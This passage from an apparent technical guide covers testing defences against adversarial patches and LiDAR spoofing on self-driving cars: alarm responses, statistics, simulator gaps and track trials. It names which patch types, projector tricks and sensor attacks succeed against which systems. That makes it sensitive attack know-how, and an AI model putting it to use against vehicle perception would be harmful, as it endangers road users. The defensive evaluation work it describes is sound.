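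AdROD-II is affected more because it must track the sign before it can detect that the sign has vanished. In the outdoor test, the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres. The table shows how many frames the car would record over those 8 metres, and how far it would travel during the three-frame wait.

| Speed | Perception rate | Frames before the patch works | Distance during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
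| 20 km/h | 20 per second | 29 | 0.8 m |
| 40 km/h | 20 per second | 14 | 1.7 m |
| 20 km/h | 5 per second | 7 | 3.3 m |
| 40 km/h | 5 per second | 3 or 4 | 6.7 m |

In the last row, missing one or two frames could prevent the tracker from establishing a track. If it does establish one, the wait uses up more than 40% of the 15 metres the car needs to stop at 4 m/s². A patch that already works when the sign comes into view would leave AdROD-II nothing to track at any speed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running the extra detectors periodically as a fallback. The stop-sign team's cell with a parked lorry would test this weakness well.

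The main results favour AdROD-I because they use 20 updates a second, while the Jetson can run it only 5.4 times a second. AdROD-I also did well at 5 updates a second, which is closer to the Jetson's speed. But for that test, Wu and colleagues describe making perception less frequent but don't mention delaying each result. A delay of 185 milliseconds adds about 2 metres of travel at 40 km/h, enough to make a narrowly safe stop marginal. A closed-loop test should include both the measured rate and the measured delay.

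### What the car does after an alarm

If AdROD-II searches long enough without finding a missing object, it issues a warning and switches the extra detectors off. The warning could mean that the attack has succeeded or that there was never anything to find, and the car's designers have to decide how the car should respond.

If an alarm triggers hard braking, which seems the cautious response, an attacker who wants to stop the car only has to set off the alarm. The safe halt suggested for AD2 has the same problem. A crude patch on a lamp post might be enough. Shen and colleagues mention that an attacker might also want to force the car to fall back on a human operator. The stop-sign team's threat model includes neither kind of attacker. If the team adds emergency braking to the defence, it also has to add an attacker who wants the car to stop to the threat model.

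GuardAD compares two responses to a manoeuvre that breaks a rule. The standard version of the safeguard asks the model to reconsider, while the other version always forces a cautious action such as stopping. Forced caution had a lower accident rate, at 29% compared with 36% for the standard version. But the score for answering driving questions fell from 42 to 38 with forced caution and rose to 52 with the standard version. Stopping is often right in the accident scenes used for these tests, so the results probably make forced stops look safer than they would be with another car close behind.

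The danger from behind is easy to estimate. Suppose both cars travel at speed $v$, the front car brakes at $a_c$, and the driver behind reacts after time $\tau$ and brakes at $a_f$. If the front car stops first, the driver behind needs a gap of at least

$$g=v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a_f}-\frac{1}{a_c}\right)$$

Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². To avoid a collision, the gap must be 25 metres if the front car brakes at 8 m/s², or 13 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s². A driver following one second behind has a gap of 14 metres, so would hit the front car in the first case and just miss it in the second. If the front car brakes at only 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by less than 4 metres before the driver behind is braking hard enough.

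The table compares four responses. The last column gives a test for each that includes a following car.

| Response | Main benefit | Main weakness | Test with following traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking hard | Works even if the car can't identify the danger | Risk of a rear-end collision; attacker can stop the car | Trigger the alarm with a car one and two seconds behind; count collisions |
| Slowing gently | Gives perception more frames and the driver behind more time | May be too late for a nearby danger | Repeat the alarm several times; record the smallest gap, overtaking and lost time |
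| Switching sensors | Can leave the speed unchanged | The other sensors may miss the same object or be under attack too | Switch in dense traffic; record sudden braking and swerving |
| Handing over | A person may understand the scene | Takes time and needs someone ready to drive | Give the driver another task; record what the car does before the takeover |

The stop-sign car has only one camera, so it can't switch to another sensor. In a car with LiDAR, the team would also measure how well the car drives with the camera switched off for several minutes, since an attacker could keep the alarm on.

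If the detector first finds a sign at 45 metres, a car travelling at 50 km/h reaches it in just over 3 seconds, which is too little time to hand control to a human. Some automated vehicles have no driver's seat, so a remote operator would have to respond, perhaps to many cars at once if someone has put up patches across a city. A human driver doesn't guarantee safety either. In GuardAD's simulator study, an experienced driver who was already in control had a collision in 7 of 20 trials when a pedestrian suddenly ran into the lane.

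False alarms may be too rare for a team to wait for them in closed-loop tests. The team can instead trigger the alarm itself, at random moments and at the worst ones, and measure how often the response causes harm. Multiplying the average harm per random alarm by the number of false alarms per hour gives the expected harm per hour of ordinary driving. For example, if a defence raises 0.2 false alarms an hour in recordings, and hard braking leads to a rear-end collision in 2% of cases with a realistic mix of following distances, the defence causes one collision every 250 hours. If the car passes an attacked sign once in 10,000 hours, that makes 40 collisions for each attack the defence could have prevented. Slowing gently instead might avoid most of those collisions, even with as many false alarms.

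## Combining results and deciding how many runs are needed

The stop-sign team records the results of its closed-loop tests in a grid. Each row is a patch, each column is a condition cell, and each box holds the number of runs in which the car crossed the line. To decide whether the defence works, the team has to summarise the grid in a few figures and estimate how much chance could have affected them, which can be a lot with ten runs per box.

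### Average over chance, worst case over attacks

The rule from the threat model, to average over chance and take the worst case over the attacker's choices, has this form for a finished grid:

$$\hat R=\max_{a}\;\sum_{c} w_c\,\frac{k_{ac}}{n_{ac}}$$

where $k_{ac}$ is the number of successes of patch $a$ in $n_{ac}$ runs in cell $c$. The weight $w_c$ is the share of real driving that the cell stands for, and the weights add up to 1. They matter because the team chose its 15 cells to cover every pair of conditions, not to match how often the conditions occur. A third of the cells have fog, which may account for only 2% of journeys.

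The following violation rates are invented. They compare two defences on roads where it rains 20% of the time.

| Patch | A, dry | A, rain | A, average | B, dry | B, rain | B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 2% | 5% | 2.6% | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Smooth | 4% | 9% | 5% | 16% | 26% | 18% |
| Natural-looking | 30% | 55% | 35% | 10% | 60% | 20% |

By the formula, defence B is better than defence A, because an attacker would choose the patch that works best against each. The natural-looking patch succeeds 35% of the time against A, while the best patch against B succeeds only 20% of the time. Averaging the violation rate over the three patches would favour A instead, at 14% against 18%. PAD and NAPGuard, two of the defences in the APDE patch benchmark, swapped places in much the same way. Comparing each defence's highest rate in the table would also favour A, at 55% against 60%,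 but those rates apply only in rain, which the attacker can't control.

Because the attacker can pick a junction on a fast road, the team calculates an average for each speed and takes the highest.

The same distinction between chance and an opponent appears in research on protecting buildings and other sites. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how to divide a limited budget between sites. The best plan against chance puts the money where it has the most effect, while the best plan against an opponent spreads it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites.

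An attacker with a projector could check the conditions first, then show the smooth pattern in dry weather and the natural-looking one in rain. This would succeed against B in 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 60% = 24.8% of runs, compared with 20% for the best printed patch. The gap can be far larger. Suppose each of 100 attacks fools an image classifier on a different one of 100 images. Each attack succeeds 1% of the time, but an attacker who picks the right one for each image always succeeds. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) uses a case like this to show that the success rate of the most successful attack in a table can understate the true error rate by almost 100%.

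*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore recommends taking the worst attack for each example. This suits malware that recomputes its attack for every frame, but it would exaggerate the danger from a printed patch, because the same patch has to stay on the sign in all weather. However, the attacker knows the junction before printing the patch, so the team can use the most harmful patch for each junction.

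Some benchmarks combine different kinds of measurement into one number. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) tested four driving algorithms in 2,352 dangerous scenarios and calculated an overall score as a weighted sum of ten metrics. These include collision rate, average acceleration and how quickly the car turns, so a smooth ride can partly make up for a crash in the overall score. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) keeps the severity of failures separate from how many cases they cover. The stop-sign team should likewise keep its counts of violations, collisions and needless stops separate.

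### Unlikely and costly attacks

A worst case can mislead if hardly anyone would carry it out. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) object that worst-case tests ignore how probable the worst case is, so they give too little information about real risk and may compare designs unfairly. That objection is right for the manoeuvres of ordinary drivers, which they were writing about. An attacker will look for the worst case, but some attacks take much more work than others. The team can therefore publish the whole grid and list beside it how much work each attack takes. A summary for the two invented defences might look like this.

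| Patch | What the attacker needs | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | A published file and a colour printer | 2.6% | 16% |
| Smooth | A copy of the detector and a day of computing | 5% | 18% |
| Natural-looking | A copy of the detector, an image generator and two weeks of work | 35% | 20% |

Readers can apply their own assumptions about which attacks are likely. If every attacker uses either the noisy or the natural-looking patch, B is safer only when more than 47% of them use the natural-looking one. A fleet operator who mainly expects vandals to download the noisy patch might reasonably choose A. But once someone posts the natural-looking patch online, it becomes as easy to get as the noisy one, so the worst case should still be the headline figure.

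*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* is stricter and calls it "not useful" to say that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y. That is fair if both attacks are equally easy to carry out, but it seems too strict for patch attacks that differ this much in difficulty.

### Why repeated runs differ

The same car can stop at a patched sign in one run and drive past it in the next. A simulator uses a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, to place other vehicles and decide how they behave. A different seed might put a van in front of the sign just as the patch loses its effect. Even the same seed may not reproduce a run exactly. Simulators such as CARLA rely on game engines, and *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) points out that the designers of these engines aim mainly for performance, whereas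 verification needs the same starting conditions and events to produce the same output every time. The team can check whether runs are repeatable by running one seed five times and comparing the results.

Runs with and without the defence should use the same random seeds, so that both cars meet the same van at the same moment. Each pair of runs then differs mainly in the defence. The match isn't perfect, because if one car brakes earlier, the traffic around it reacts differently.

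Results also vary with training, because retraining the masking program with different random starting values produces a slightly different program, which may miss different patches. A manufacturer needs to test only the version it will install, but researchers who claim that a method works need to train it several times and test each version.

*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark for vision-language-action models, shows how much pairing and retraining matter. It tests driving with blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded images, not attacks, and most of its tests are open-loop. Each model plans four seconds of driving in 12,146 scenes from 136 recorded drives and gets a score from 0 to 100. Fu and colleagues estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw 136 drives at random from the original 136, allowing repeats, recalculate the result, and do this 5,000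 times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% interval. They resample whole drives because scenes from the same drive resemble each other and so aren't independent evidence.

Fu and colleagues' best model, DriveBase+, scored 91.27 on clean images, with an interval from 90.51 to 92.02. A closely related model, DriveBase-8B, scored 0.03 points less. When they compared the two models scene by scene, the interval for this difference was −0.09 to 0.16, one sixth as wide as the interval for DriveBase+'s score. It is narrower because both models do worse on the same scenes, so most of the variation between scenes cancels out.

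These intervals account for the choice of scenes but not for random variation between training runs. Averaged over clean and degraded images, DriveBase+ scored 0.11 points higher than DriveBase-8B. Repeating the last stage of training with another seed lowered DriveBase+'s score by 0.10 points and DriveBase-8B's by 0.14. Comparing the second DriveBase+ with the first DriveBase-8B would therefore have shown practically no difference. With matching seeds, the lead was 0.11 points the first time and 0.15 the second. So a team that retrains a defence should also retrain whatever it compares the defence with, and report whether the difference has the same sign every time.

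### How many runs are enough

Suppose a car never fails in $n$ independent runs. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A car that completes all 220 Bench2Drive routes without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 1.4% on routes of this kind. If it completes all five routes for one type of hazard, its failure rate on that hazard could still be 45%. Ten repeats without a violation in one of the stop-sign team's cells are compatible with a violation rate of up to 26%. To show that a rate is below 1%, the team would need 299 runs without a failure.

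Three successful repeats of the same trial, such as those of the stopping attack by Wong and colleagues, are little evidence of how often an attack works. A patch that works in only 37% of runs would succeed in all three runs about once in every 20 sets of three. If the simulator repeats a run exactly, three runs with one seed provide no more information than one.

Comparing two rates usually takes more runs than bounding one. To have an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the test needs about

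$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. An arm here is the car with the defence or the car without it.

| Failure rate without defence | With defence | Runs per arm, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 38 |
| 30% | 20% | 293 |
| 10% | 5% | 434 |

Pairing can reduce these numbers a lot. Only pairs in which one car fails and the other doesn't say anything about the difference. If $\psi$ is the share of such pairs and $\Delta$ is the difference between the rates, the number of pairs needed is about

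$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-\Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Suppose collisions fall from 30% to 20% because the defence prevents a collision in 12% of pairs and causes one in 2%. The outcomes then differ in 14% of pairs, so $\psi$ is 0.14, and the team needs 108 pairs instead of 293 unpaired runs per arm. If the outcomes in each pair were unrelated, the team would need 296 pairs, so pairing would not reduce the number of runs.

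By these standards, ten runs are far too few to judge a single box. Three violations in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%. The grid is still useful for finding patterns across many boxes and deciding where to look next.

### The worst of many noisy results

Taking a maximum makes noise worse. Suppose 13 patches each have a true success rate of 10% in each of 15 cells. With ten runs for each of the 195 patch-cell pairs, the highest measured rate would average about 42% by chance. If the team first averaged each patch over all 15 cells, the highest patch average would be about 14%.

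Fu and colleagues measured how much the same effect can inflate scores. Some driving papers have a model plan each scene several times, use the correct answer to pick the best plan, and report that plan's score. For most of the planners that Fu and colleagues tested, picking the best of six plans this way added 0.90 to 1.34 points, more than the 0.83-point gap between the best and fifth-best earlier methods. Picking the best of ten intermediate versions of a model by overall score added only 0.15 points, probably because averaging over thousands of scenes had already removed most of the noise.

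The remedy is to rerun the apparent worst cases with fresh seeds and report only the new runs. If a bad result was luck, it will mostly disappear. The team should rerun the worst few combinations because the worst attack may have ranked second or third in the first round.

Testing many boxes for a difference between the two arms causes a similar problem. With 195 boxes and a 5% significance level, about ten could look significant even if the defence did nothing. Fu and colleagues don't adjust their intervals for the number of comparisons, so a few of their many small differences may also be due to chance. Before the first run, it helps to name the one or two comparisons that matter.

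### Rare crashes and importance sampling

Some hazards are too rare for any affordable number of ordinary runs. If a crash happens once in 100,000 junctions, a simulator that reproduces normal traffic would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more frequent and then corrects for having done so. Let $f(x)$ be the probability density of a traffic situation $x$ on real roads, and $f^*(x)$ its density in the test. With $I(x_i)=1$ if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimated crash rate is

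$$\hat\gamma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{f^*(x_i)}$$

Say another car cuts in sharply at one junction in 1,000, and the team makes this happen in half of its runs. Each crash after a cut-in then counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a crash. If 60 of 1,000 runs end in such a crash, the estimated rate is 60 × 0.002/1,000, or 1.2 crashes per 10,000 junctions. By the formulas of Zhao and colleagues, about 640 runs would be enough to estimate this rate to within 20% at 80% confidence, compared with about 340,000 runs with ordinary sampling.

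Zhao and colleagues built their model of cut-ins from about 174,000 lane changes recorded on real roads, in all of which the gap to the car behind was shrinking. They used it to test a simulated car with cruise control and emergency braking, and estimated its crash rate from about 4,000 simulated miles instead of 47 million. Part of this reduction came from skipping the driving between lane changes. For conflicts, in which the cars come too close but don't necessarily touch, importance sampling alone reduced the number of simulated cut-ins by a factor of 16, from about 5,900 to 364.

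The gain was smaller for a complete driving system. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, simulated a motorway with five other vehicles, whose behaviour they learned from recorded traffic. Their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling, partly by boxing the car in and making the vehicles behind it faster. Xu and colleagues warn that such methods may consistently underestimate the risk of complex systems. This can happen if the altered traffic rarely includes an unexpected kind of crash, because the estimate then leaves it out.

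Importance sampling suits random hazards better than attackers because it needs $f$, the real frequency of each situation. As O'Kelly and colleagues point out, the resulting probability is meaningful only if that distribution can be estimated. Traffic recordings show how often drivers cut in, but not how often people will put a certain patch on a stop sign, and that frequency would change as soon as attackers learned which patch works. The team can still search for the most harmful patch first, then use importance sampling to average over rare traffic with that patch in place.

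### A budget for the stop-sign test

The team's main grid has 13 attacks: three from each of the four patch families, plus the randomly coloured control patch. In each family, one patch is computed on other detectors, one is computed on the car's own detector, and the third is a less conspicuous version of the second. With 15 cells, two arms and 10 repeats, the main grid needs 13 × 15 × 2 × 10 = 3,900 runs, or 130 hours at two minutes each, and the whole test needs more.

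| Stage | Calculation | Runs | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grid | 13 patches × 15 cells × 2 arms × 10 | 3,900 | 130 |
| Three extra cells | 13 patches × 3 cells × 2 arms × 10 | 780 | 26 |
| Clean sign | 18 cells × 2 arms × 10 | 360 | 12 |
| Adaptive patches | 4 patches × 18 cells × 1 arm × 10 | 720 | 24 |
| Fresh-seed repeats | 5 combinations × 2 arms × 300 | 3,000 | 100 |
| Total | | 8,760 | 292 |

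Ten computers could finish this in little more than a day. The hours don't include the search for the patches, which may well take longer.

The attacker who knows the defence makes one adaptive patch for each family. The team tests these patches only on the defended car, since an attacker would have no reason to use them on an undefended one. If the developers change the masking program, the team has to compute new patches, because the old ones may not exploit weaknesses in the new version.

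Extra runs should go where they could change the verdict. In the main grid, each combination of a patch and a speed has 30 runs with the defence, ten in each of three cells. The team ranks these combinations, along with those for the adaptive patches, by weighted violation rate and repeats the five worst with 300 new seeds in each arm. For the repeats, it draws light and weather at random in the same proportions as on the car's intended roads, so these runs can include conditions missing from the 15 cells, such as a foggy day at 60 km/h.

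Cells in which the defended car seems to do worse than the undefended one are also worth running again. More runs would not help if the patch never affects the undefended car, or if that car already runs the sign when there is no patch on it. The team picked the three extra cells because they are difficult, so it leaves them out of the average and reports their results separately.

Before the first run, the team writes down what will count as a pass, so that they aren't tempted to simply pick the largest gain afterwards. Fu and colleagues did this for a training change meant to make models more robust. Robustness had to improve on both groups of degraded images, and the interval for the change on clean images had to stay above −0.5 points. One variant improved robustness to blur and darkness by 2.23 points but failed because it lost 0.51 on clean images, while another gained only 1.11 points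 and passed.

The stop-sign team's rule might be:

- Strength of the test: at every speed for which the team claims protection, at least one patch makes the undefended car run the sign in half of its runs. Where none does, the result is inconclusive, not a pass.
- Protection: in the fresh-seed repeats, the defended car runs the sign at most 21 times in 300 with each of the five combinations.
- Ordinary driving: in the 180 pairs of runs with a clean sign, the defence causes at most one violation or needless stop that the undefended car avoids.
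- False alarms: the defence triggers no false response in 300 hours of recorded ordinary driving.

The limit of 21 in 300 is 7%, which is low enough to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10%. The team needs no correction for multiple tests because all five combinations have to pass, so a defence with a true rate of 10% or more in even one of them would pass at most 5% of the time. However, some good defences will fail. A defence with a true rate of 5% in each of the five combinations would pass only about 78% of the time. By the same 3/$n$ rule used for runs, no false alarms in 300 hours means a true rate below about one per 100 hours.

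The rule also has to cover runs interrupted by software faults. If the simulator crashes, the team repeats the run with the same seed. If the driving software stops producing output, the run counts as a failure, much as Fu and colleagues give an invalid plan a score of zero. Otherwise, a defence that overloads the car's computer could improve its results by crashing the driving software in the hardest cells.

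## Checking simulated results with physical tests

More runs make the stop-sign team's simulated violation rates more precise, but they can't correct an error in the simulator, because every run repeats it. If the simulated brakes respond too fast, running 300 new seeds will only narrow the confidence interval around a wrong rate. Physical tests can reveal such errors, but they are slow and expensive, so the team can run only a few.

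### What simulators get wrong

Some simulation errors make an attack look more effective than it would be on the road, and others make it look less effective. Many can do either, depending on the patch and the defence.

| Omitted or simplified | How this can favour the attacker | How this can favour the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Printed colour | The patch keeps colours that no printer can produce | Vivid colours make the patch easier to find |
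| Glare | Reflections never wash out the patch | Reflections never hide the sign or trigger a false alarm |
| Camera processing | Noise reduction and compression never blur the patch's fine detail | The patch keeps the sharp edges that the masking program looks for |
| Sensor electronics | The attacker can put false LiDAR points anywhere | The sensor's protective features work perfectly |
| Vehicle dynamics | The simulated brakes are weaker than real ones | The simulated brakes respond instantly |

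When optimising a patch, attackers can add a non-printability score, which penalises colours far from those a printer can produce. Without this score, a patch might work in a simulator but fail when printed. Shen and colleagues included the score when they recomputed the RP2 patches for PASS, their simulation platform.

Errors in vehicle dynamics are easier to calculate. If real brakes take 0.2 seconds longer to respond than simulated ones, a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres farther before it starts to slow down, which can turn a safe stop into a violation. A simulator may also skip the step that an attack exploits. If it gives the planner the true distance to every obstacle, the repeating patterns that fooled a commercial stereo camera will have no effect.

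### A printed stop sign in simulation and on a road

Shen and colleagues checked part of PASS on a closed-off, dead-end road. They printed a ShapeShifter pattern, fixed it over a portable stop sign and drove towards it 20 times at 10 mph, starting 300 feet (91 metres) away and varying the sign's position. An iPhone 11 on the windscreen recorded the drives. They then ran a detector on every frame and compared its confidence over time with that from one simulated drive on a similar road. The correlation averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. They concluded that the simulation was accurate enough for security tests of this kind.

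But a correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, not whether they have the same values. Suppose the simulated confidence varies evenly between 0.10 and 0.25, and the real confidence is always 0.25 higher. The correlation is a perfect 1. Yet with a detection threshold of 0.3, which PASS used for this detector, the simulated car misses the sign in every frame and the real car finds it in every frame. Lin's concordance coefficient is a better measure because it also penalises differences in level and spread:

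$$\rho_c=\frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the simulated values ($x$) and the real ones ($y$). In the example, $\rho_c$ is only 0.06.

Distance alone could account for part of the 0.75 correlation. At 91 metres the sign is probably too small for the detector to find in either setting, so both series would start near zero and change as the car gets closer. Calculating the correlation within short distance bands would remove most of this effect. Shen and colleagues also report that every correlation was statistically significant, but that adds little because each drive of about 20 seconds produced about 400 frames. With 400 independent frames, any correlation above 0.1 would be significant. Successive frames aren't independent, so the usual test doesn't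 apply.

The comparison covered one attack, one detector and one speed, with a phone camera and no defence. In simulation, the attack made the car run the sign at 10 mph. The 20 drives can't confirm that result because the software didn't drive the car.

Two other comparisons in the same paper are more informative because they involve success rates. ShapeShifter reported success at 11 of 15 combinations of distance and angle. The simulated version succeeded at 12, differing only at 25 feet, straight ahead. RP2 hid the sign in 66.4% of simulated frames, compared with 63.5% in the original outdoor tests. These results are good evidence that the simulator gets the overall strength of these attacks about right. However, Shen and colleagues had recomputed the patterns, and a slightly stronger or weaker pattern could have offset an error in the simulator.

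### Photographs of printed patches

Zheng and colleagues included defences in their physical tests. They printed 30 patches for their pedestrian benchmark, APDE, and took 540 photographs with an iPhone 16 Pro, varying the distance (3, 6 or 9 metres), the light (five levels) and the angle (from −90 to 90 degrees). Average precision (AP) for detecting people rose from about 60 at close range to 85 at 9 metres, so the patches lost much of their effect within a few metres. Defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight on, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the patches and helped the defences. Testing only from the side in bright sunlight would therefore overrate every defence.

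Defences that did well on digital images generally did well on the photographs too, but PAD didn't. Although it was a close second to NutNet against digital patches, several other defences did better on the photographs because PAD mistook people for patches and erased them. The digital tests gave little sign of this problem, since PAD lowered AP on clean digital images by only about 1 point. The lighting, the phone's image processing or the printed patches could have caused the errors. Photographing the same people without patches would help identify the cause, because if PAD still erased them, that would rule out the patches.

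These photographs are better for checking rankings than for checking how a car would drive. Each patch has only 18 photographs, too few to cover every combination of distance, light and angle. All of them were taken within 9 metres of the patch, and a car travelling at 50 km/h can't stop in that distance.

### Tests between simulation and the road

Other methods combine real parts with simulated ones, or keep the software from controlling a full-size car. Each method can validate only the parts that are real.

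*METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that connects the CARLA simulator to physical vehicles. It supports three levels of testing. In software-in-the-loop tests, everything runs on ordinary computers. Hardware-in-the-loop tests add physical equipment, such as the car's own computer or a cockpit with a human driver, and can expose delays. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the commands go to a real vehicle, so real brakes and tyres determine where it stops. The platform supports two small laboratory vehicles and five commercial cars, including two Tesla models, and can record every time a human driver takes over. But if the camera images still come from CARLA, an adversarial patch keeps its simulated colours. The platform could be used to compare simulated and physical results, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison.

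A driving system that learned from real photographs may also drive badly in a simulator just because the images look artificial. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore connects a traffic simulator to an image generator, which turns the positions of vehicles and lane markings into realistic camera images. The system under test first drives through recorded traffic. In a second run, another vehicle takes a plausible path chosen to cause a collision if the system repeats its first path. Adding this hostile vehicle reduced the share of recorded segments completed from 87% to 40% for the driving system UniAD and from 81% to 41% for another, VAD.

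UniAD scored 18.5 for detecting objects in the generated images and 37.9 in the real ones, though people may find the generated images convincing. Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to the hostile traffic, not to image quality. Poor images can't explain the whole drop, since the runs without a hostile vehicle used generated images too. But poor images could have enlarged the drop if they made the systems notice the hostile vehicle late. The loop also ran only twice a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres between steps. The method validates reactions to traffic more than reactions to patches, because the generator receives the positions of objects but not the exact pattern on their surfaces. To test a patch, a tester would have to paste it into each finished image.

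Small robot cars have real cameras, computers and motors, and a crash does little harm. Nguyen, Lee and Husain attacked two such vehicles in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*. The vehicles steered by camera at 1 to 2 metres a second. Each attack was tested in ten runs, each with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds of attack. One attack, PGD, computed harmful noise for the camera images while the car drove. It disturbed the steering, made processing about 35 times slower and cut the frame rate by 69%. A simulator that waits for each computation to finish would have shown the steering error but not the overload. False lane lines from a projector disturbed the steering about two thirds as much as PGD did, without adding any computing load.

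The projected lines were the only physical attack in the study, since the others altered data inside the vehicle. The vehicle with the simpler controller was 18% more susceptible to false steering commands, so results differed even between two toy-sized cars with the same type of neural network. Above 3 metres a second, normal steering varied so much that the effects of attacks were hard to distinguish. These vehicles are therefore useful for checking timing and software, but not for estimating how often a full-size car would run a stop sign.

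A team can also run software on a full-size car without letting it drive. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested three path-planning models on an Audi Q8 at real junctions without connecting their outputs to the controls. The attacks slightly changed the 97 numbers that describe the car, its lane and nearby objects. Without an attack, the average error in the planned path was below 0.08 metres. Under the strongest attack, the end of the path was up to about 8 metres off. It isn't clear that any physical attack could do this, because the attacker could change all 97 numbers at once, including those that record whether an object exists. Still, the arrangement would suit the masking program well, because the team could run it on live camera images in ordinary traffic and record its false alarms and delays with no risk that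 it would make the car brake.

### How results vary by product

Manufacturers keep their driving software secret, so simulations usually use public models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie et al., 2024) tested whether attacks on public models also work on commercial cars. The researchers used three published methods to compute patches on two public detectors, then tried the patches on four recent cars from best-selling brands. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits. The researchers ran each test three times, driving at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display didn't show the sign when the driver needed it.

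Of 30 combinations of method, detector, car and sign, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two worked every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, giving an overall success rate of 6.7%. The methods' developers had found an average success rate of 51.6% when they tried patches from one detector on others. Their results also poorly predicted which method would work. FTE had the highest published rate, 89.8%, and had fooled one unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this study. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and produced one of the two successes. However, with only three repeats, a patch that always failed could have a true success rate of up to 63%.

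Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed it. Showing them a sign for one second was enough, even if it then stayed out of sight for a minute. To fool such a car, a hiding attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. If the car has $n$ independent chances and the attack succeeds at each with probability $p$, the overall success rates are

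$$P_{\text{hide}}=p^{\,n}\qquad\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-(1-p)^n$$

Over 20 chances, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each one succeeds overall only 12% of the time, because it must work every time. A fake sign needs to work only once, so a 10% success rate at each chance gives it an 88% overall success rate. The simulated tracker in PASS discarded a hidden sign after 2 seconds. Compared with these three cars, it makes hiding attacks more likely to succeed and fake signs less likely to.

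Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that this memory is a major reason for the low success rate. It can't be the only reason, because every patch failed on the one car without it, and the car that two patches fooled did have it.

A test on one car can therefore overstate or understate how well an attack works on other cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues would have found a success rate of 33% if they had tested only the stop-sign function of their vulnerable car, and zero if they had tested only one of the other three cars.

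LiDAR results also depend on the product tested. Earlier spoofing studies had used a single model, the VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine and found that key assumptions of the earlier attacks failed for the eight more recent ones. Many newer LiDARs randomly vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, called a fingerprint. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, these features were originally meant to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds* reports that the features largely prevented attackers from adding fake objects, but an attack that hides real objects worked on both old and new sensors.

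Nagata and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their attack on LiDAR-based positioning. Their method assumes that the attacker knows the sensor's scan pattern, and it may be less effective against sensors with random timing or fingerprints. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) notes, however, that adaptive attacks still work against LiDARs with timing fingerprints. A simulator therefore favours the attacker on many newer sensors if it lets them add points at will, but favours the defence if it treats a fingerprint as perfect protection. Testers should report the exact sensor or car model and its software version with every physical result.

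### A track test for the stop-sign defence

The stop-sign team can't repeat 8,760 simulated runs on a closed track, so it selects a few combinations of conditions to test there. It should decide how to choose them before it sees any simulated results, or it might favour combinations where the simulator looks believable. Choosing the combinations with the most extreme simulated results would also be misleading, because those results are extreme partly by chance, so the track results would tend to be less extreme even if the simulator were perfect.

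The team's track has sprinklers but no way to make fog. Its rule is to take every cell without fog at the lowest, middle and highest speeds. That selects six of the 15 main cells:

- 20 km/h: dry by day, rain at dusk
- 40 km/h: dry at dusk, rain at night
- 60 km/h: rain by day, dry at night

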